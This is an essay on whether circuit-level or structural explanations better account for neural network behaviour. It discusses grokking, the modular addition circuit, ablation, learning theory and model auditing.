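The circuits proposed for addition and for copying from a prompt explain particular networks well. When researchers ablated parts of real networks, they saw the expected damage, but other networks with the same ability often had different circuits. Many structural accounts cover a wide range of networks, but several assume an idealised network or don't explain why training would produce the property they start from.

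Accounts of grokking are an exception, since most of them don't specify a circuit yet they pass as many tests as circuit explanations do. Researchers could set the supposed cause before training, then watch a real network learn. Compact proofs are an exception in the other direction, since they start from a circuit but each covers only one set of weights. An account's success seems to depend more on whether someone intervened on a real network than on whether the account identifies parts.

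*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* helps to show why the two kinds of explanation are hard to compare fairly. It classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The account of the addition circuit describes the parts of one trained network and rests on experiments, while the margin theorem describes the best possible network in a whole class and rests on a proof. Because the two differ in so many ways, any advantage of one over the other may not come from whether it identifies parts.

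### Do circuits give mechanistic explanations?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real things rather than convenient fictions, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and be falsifiable by experiment. An explanation that only appeals to a general law doesn't qualify, because it leaves out the chain of causes.

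Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish between matching a network's behaviour and matching its mechanism. An explanation matches the behaviour if it gives the same outputs, and matches the mechanism only if its intermediate steps also agree with the network's internal signals at each layer. The addition circuit comes close to meeting this stricter standard, since formulas could replace the outputs of most of its units without reducing accuracy. The patch formula for diffusion models often predicts the finished images well, but nothing in it corresponds to the network's layers.

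Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes Varma and colleagues' account of grokking. The account is about circuits, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that it relies on a hypothesised quantity, circuit efficiency, instead of real entities. Requiring real entities seems too strict as a general standard for explanation, because Varma and colleagues could measure the quantities that define efficiency and used the idea to make a successful prediction. The definition works better as a description of one research field, which is how Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly use it.

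The best argument for seeking mechanisms is that they can help people anticipate behaviour that ordinary testing misses. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake, and meant they could expect similar ones with other labels. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on it.

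Kästner and Crook also discuss InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe its algorithm. One of the researchers built an artificial version of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. This is stronger evidence than a hand-built copy usually gives, because the researchers copied the structure of the connections they had already traced in the trained network.

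Stein, in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, argues that central examples of mechanistic interpretability research are not mechanistic explanations. Several philosophers think that sufficiently complex systems can't be divided into parts in the way a mechanistic explanation requires, and neural networks appear to be that complex. So either networks are simpler than they look, or researchers in the field aren't providing the explanations they claim to. Stein argues that the evidence is against the first possibility.

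Kästner and Crook reply that a system can be more or less decomposable, and that the only way to find out how far a network can be decomposed is to try. They add that the parts don't have to be units or layers. The addition network supports their view, because its computation separates neatly into five frequencies even though its individual units would be a poor choice of parts. Stein's conclusion therefore can't hold for every network.

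It is more plausible for language models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The damage then depends on how the whole network responds as well as on what the missing heads did. Neuroscientists met the same problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so neither result alone shows what the region does.

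Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers have to establish several things separately. A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers may know that a component affects the network's behaviour without knowing what it computes. They may also know the function of each component without knowing how those functions depend on one another.

Experiments on mice show that a mechanistic explanation is possible even when parts interact. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, both halves of a motor region show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. It took both experiments to show that the two halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other.

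The same approach requires far more tests in a large network. With 1,000 attention heads, there are about half a million pairs to test and 166 million groups of three. Researchers can avoid most of these tests only if they already have a good idea of which heads work together. Stein is right that finding important components is often not enough for a mechanistic explanation. This is a reason for more demanding experiments, but it doesn't show that networks have no mechanisms.

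### Does complexity favour global explanations?

Rabiza thinks growing complexity favours structural explanations. In a large network, each component's behaviour depends on so many other components that dividing the network into parts becomes impractical. A global property, such as the pattern of connections, gives researchers fewer variables to follow. A description of that property can also apply to networks whose internal mechanisms differ.

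Kästner and Crook answer that researchers don't have to examine every parameter. Networks often repeat the same arrangement, for example in groups of units that detect the same shape at different angles, so someone who understands one of these units largely understands the rest. Researchers can also stop at a fairly abstract description if it is detailed enough for their purpose.

Even if this answer fails for the largest models, global properties may not explain their behaviour. Stier and Granitzer, whose work Rabiza discusses, turned random graphs into 10,000 sparse networks and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. For each node, they measured the distance to the node farthest from it. Networks in which this distance varied more from node to node tended to be more accurate. Rabiza suggests that short routes help signals travel during training, while long routes allow more processing.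 That is plausible, but the networks also differed in other ways, including their number of connections, which ranged from 97 to 4,365. The correlation therefore doesn't show that changing the distances alone would change the accuracy.

Rabiza accepts that much of this work provides only "candidate explanations", because it shows correlation but not dependence. Better evidence exists for networks that take graphs as input. For example, such a network might predict that a person will play basketball because they belong to a group of friends who like ball games. Some explanation methods remove connections from the friendship graph until the prediction changes, then run the network again to check the result. This shows that the prediction depends on those connections, but it explains only one prediction from one input, not why the network generalises.

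Rabiza's argument from complexity against mechanistic explanations also works against global ones, because, as Rabiza acknowledges, an intervention on one topological property tends to change others too. The best-supported structural explanations in the table come from proofs or from experiments on small networks, where researchers can also find circuits. For very large networks, neither kind of explanation yet has much evidence of this quality.

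Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that complexity rules out causal explanations of deep networks. The main example is a network that scores film reviews from negative to positive. Its attention weights seem to show which words mattered, such as "waste" in a bad review. Jain and Wallace changed the weights to emphasise words such as "was", and the network gave the same score. Grimsley thinks this experiment also fails as a causal test of the whole network. A proper test would change one factor and hold everything else fixed, which Grimsley considers impossible when so many nodes depend on one another.

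Researchers can set any internal signal in a network to any value and measure the effects, as the ablations of the addition network show, but it is harder to work out what those effects mean. They can also find out what a network's behaviour depends on without looking inside it, as the experiments on output scale and grokking show.

Grimsley prefers non-causal accounts, but argues that many fail too. In one unsuccessful approach, one network plays the video game *Frogger* and a second produces reasons for its moves, based on what human players said in similar situations. The reasons may sound convincing, but they don't describe what happened inside the first network. A structural explanation can fail in the same way if it gives people a satisfying picture of a network without evidence that the picture is accurate.

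### If a network is a mathematical object

Buijsman questions an assumption behind much of this dispute, that explaining a network means finding causes. A network is software that can run on many different computers. The electrical events in a computer's chips are causes and effects, but the network itself is a mathematical function, and on this view, the numbers in a function don't cause anything. A strictly causal-mechanical account would therefore describe the chips instead of the network.

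Buijsman keeps almost everything else people want from a causal explanation. Changing the input changes the output, and changing the training data changes the learned function. Philosophers have precise conditions for a proper intervention. For example, it must affect the outcome only through the factor under study. Experiments on networks can meet all these conditions if one replaces "cause" with counterfactual dependence. The order of steps in a program gives the explanation its direction, since an earlier step can affect a later one but not the reverse.

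If Buijsman is right, mechanists can't reject structural explanations just because they are not causal, since circuit explanations would not be causal either. Both kinds of explanation would have to show what depends on what. Researchers could keep running the same experiments, and the philosophical question would make little difference to their results.

Buijsman's account is weakest on explanations by constraint, which don't follow the steps of a program. Buijsman admits that the direction of these explanations needs another source and doesn't propose a single one. Buijsman's example also shows why counterfactual claims need testing. He infers from the information bottleneck theory that deep networks would have overfitted much more without a compression phase, but this is false for the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied.

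### The physics and biology of neural networks

Researchers who build these explanations are less concerned with whether networks contain causes. Simon and colleagues argue that people can study deep learning at several levels, as they study nature. They compare their proposed "learning mechanics" to physics and the study of circuits to biology, and they see room for a psychology that studies a model's abilities, personality and goals. They want learning mechanics to start from the basic facts of training, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and be simple, useful and explicit about where it fails.

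Simon and colleagues don't expect a theory of training to replace research on circuits. Such a theory describes quantities such as loss and the size of weights, and has no terms for what a feature means. Nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. They think the theory could instead be used to test assumptions that circuit researchers often make, for example that a behaviour depends on a limited set of components, and to explain how circuits form. They compare this with the role of evolution in biology, where knowing how an organ developed makes it easier to understand.

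Mechanistic discoveries have also prompted theoretical work. The discoveries of induction heads and of the waves in addition networks both led to theories of how they form, though in both cases theorists were explaining results that experimenters already had.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time. They argue that theories of small pieces are useful in the meantime, and cite rules for transferring training settings from small models to large ones. Those rules are a real success, but a narrow one. Learning mechanics describes training through broad statistics, so even a mature version wouldn't reveal which algorithm a particular network had learned. For example, someone auditing a network that adds can't tell from its loss whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

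Biderman and colleagues make the opposite complaint, calling most research on circuits "fundamentally descriptive" because it reports what a finished network computes without explaining why training produced it. They suggest three signs of progress, each harder to achieve than the last: predicting a property of a model before training ends, correcting training partway through, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen property. They add that these abilities are not enough by themselves, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past results without knowing what causes it.

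The history of a network can change what researchers think of its parts. Some units in image classifiers respond almost only to one class of image, and studying them looked like a promising way to understand these networks. Leavitt and Morcos found that such units harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues later showed that networks have them anyway because they are left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have concluded that these units were the main reason it performed well.

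Researchers can also intervene on how a mechanism develops. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure, and that their grammar improves soon afterwards. By changing when this representation appeared, they confirmed that it helps bring about the improvement. This explanation identifies something inside the network and also helps answer the etiological question.

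Calling the mechanistic work merely descriptive is too harsh, because Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition network predicts what happens when someone removes a frequency. It answers the constitutive question, whether or not anyone knows why training produced the circuit. But Biderman and colleagues are right that finding a circuit in one model may reveal little about the next. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that the overall mechanisms in language models stayed consistent across training and model size, while the components involved kept changing.

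Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that an explanation may stay the same at a higher level while the parts beneath it change. Researchers who want a stable description of a circuit therefore have to make it more abstract. A mechanistic explanation as general as the abstract algorithm for modular addition is much more like a structural one.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar question whether puzzles such as grokking and double descent deserve so much attention. They argue that there is little evidence of these phenomena in practical applications, and that inventing a separate hypothesis for each one, as researchers often do, does little for the field as a whole. They recommend that researchers keep studying the puzzles, but use them to test and refine broad theories, and judge the results by whether they lead to useful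 knowledge.

The research on grokking partly supports them. Song and Ye's formulas for a race between memorising and generalising need recalibration for each training set-up, so they may be of little use elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues instead used grokking to test a general idea about when networks learn features, and that idea also applies to networks that never grok. But practical use doesn't reliably predict which small problems will be informative. The dispute over how networks combine permutations improved no product, but its lesson about ablation matters to anyone studying the circuits of a commercial model.

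### Description, a different question or a better answer

Some structural accounts only describe, as critics can say of Corneanu and colleagues' method of estimating test accuracy from topology. Others lead to results that a description alone would give no reason to expect. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that grokking could be reversed, and Wang and colleagues' theory implied the right features for XOR.

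A more generous view is that structural accounts and circuits explain different things. This view fits most of the entries in the table. For example, the addition circuit and the margin theorem can both be correct, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

In a few cases, however, a structural account answers the same question better. The clearest example is the delay before generalisation in grokking. Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit but could not predict when the network would generalise. Kumar and colleagues could remove the delay by changing the output scale, so their account explains the delay better, even though it doesn't include the circuit.

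A fuller mechanistic account might trace how the output scale affects each wave as the circuit forms. That account would be worth having, but it would add detail to the dependence that Kumar and colleagues found, and would still have to include the output scale. The output scale is a cause, as mechanists can point out, but this shows only that some structural explanations are causal.

Diffusion models without attention are probably another example, because the reason they produce new images doesn't depend on how their filters work. However, nobody has a complete circuit to compare with the formula.

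We can often tell which explanation is better by changing the parts of a network while keeping the structural fact the same. The structural explanation is better if the outcome stays the same, and the mechanistic one is better if it changes. For example, networks that use the Clock algorithm and networks that use the Pizza algorithm both fill in the addition table correctly, so an explanation of why both succeed should leave out the difference between their circuits. But only a description of the circuit can explain the characteristic mistakes a Pizza network makes when an experimenter restricts it to one frequency.

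The evidence suggests that structural explanations usually answer a different question from mechanistic ones, and sometimes answer the same question better. It doesn't support a general preference for either kind.

### What people can predict, change and audit

Circuits are most useful for predicting how a particular network will respond to unusual inputs, as with the labelled apple. They help less before training, when there is no circuit to inspect, but structural accounts can be useful at that stage. Biderman and colleagues point out that laboratories already use scaling laws to plan training runs and notice when a run is going wrong. These laws predict the loss fairly well, but predicting a model's particular abilities or biases is much harder. The theories of in-context learning and grokking predict more specific behaviour, although so far only on simple tasks.

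People need to know something about a finished model's parts to change it. A circuit can show which components to remove or overwrite, but other components may compensate, so the change needs testing on many kinds of input. Avoiding an unwanted behaviour in the next model requires knowing how that behaviour depends on training.

Neither kind of explanation is yet good enough for many practical problems. Biderman and colleagues describe how OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Developers could instead try to design training data that makes the model draw women in a profession as often as they work in it, but matching that proportion in the data isn't enough, and no known training method produces the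 desired result. A useful structural theory would let developers calculate the right proportion to use in the training data.

Auditing a model means checking what it will do, often before anyone depends on it. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system should understand its capacities and limitations. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires knowledge of how the whole system works, because nobody can test every input. They are probably right for systems whose failures would be serious. But an auditor who relied on a known circuit could miss the rare inputs that other components handle. Compact proofs avoid this problem, but so far only for very simple tasks.

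An auditor may also find a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, can produce plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Auditors should therefore apply their methods to an untrained network as well. If the results for both networks look equally meaningful, they don't show what the trained network has learned.

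An auditor can learn from a structural result what no model could do. Buijsman's example is a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about fairness between two groups. Suppose a test for carriers of a disease is right for 90 per cent of carriers and 90 per cent of non-carriers in both groups. If half of one group and a fifth of the other are carriers, the test will identify 50 per cent of the first group as carriers and 26 per cent of the second. Making these shares equal would require the test to be more accurate for carriers or non-carriers in one group than in the other. Except in special cases, such as groups with equal shares of carriers, no classifier can satisfy all three standards of fairness: equal accuracy for carriers, equal accuracy for non-carriers, and equal shares identified as carriers.

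An auditor therefore doesn't need to examine the network to reject a developer's claim to have met all three. But to find out which carriers the test misses and why, the auditor has to test the network on real cases or study its circuits.
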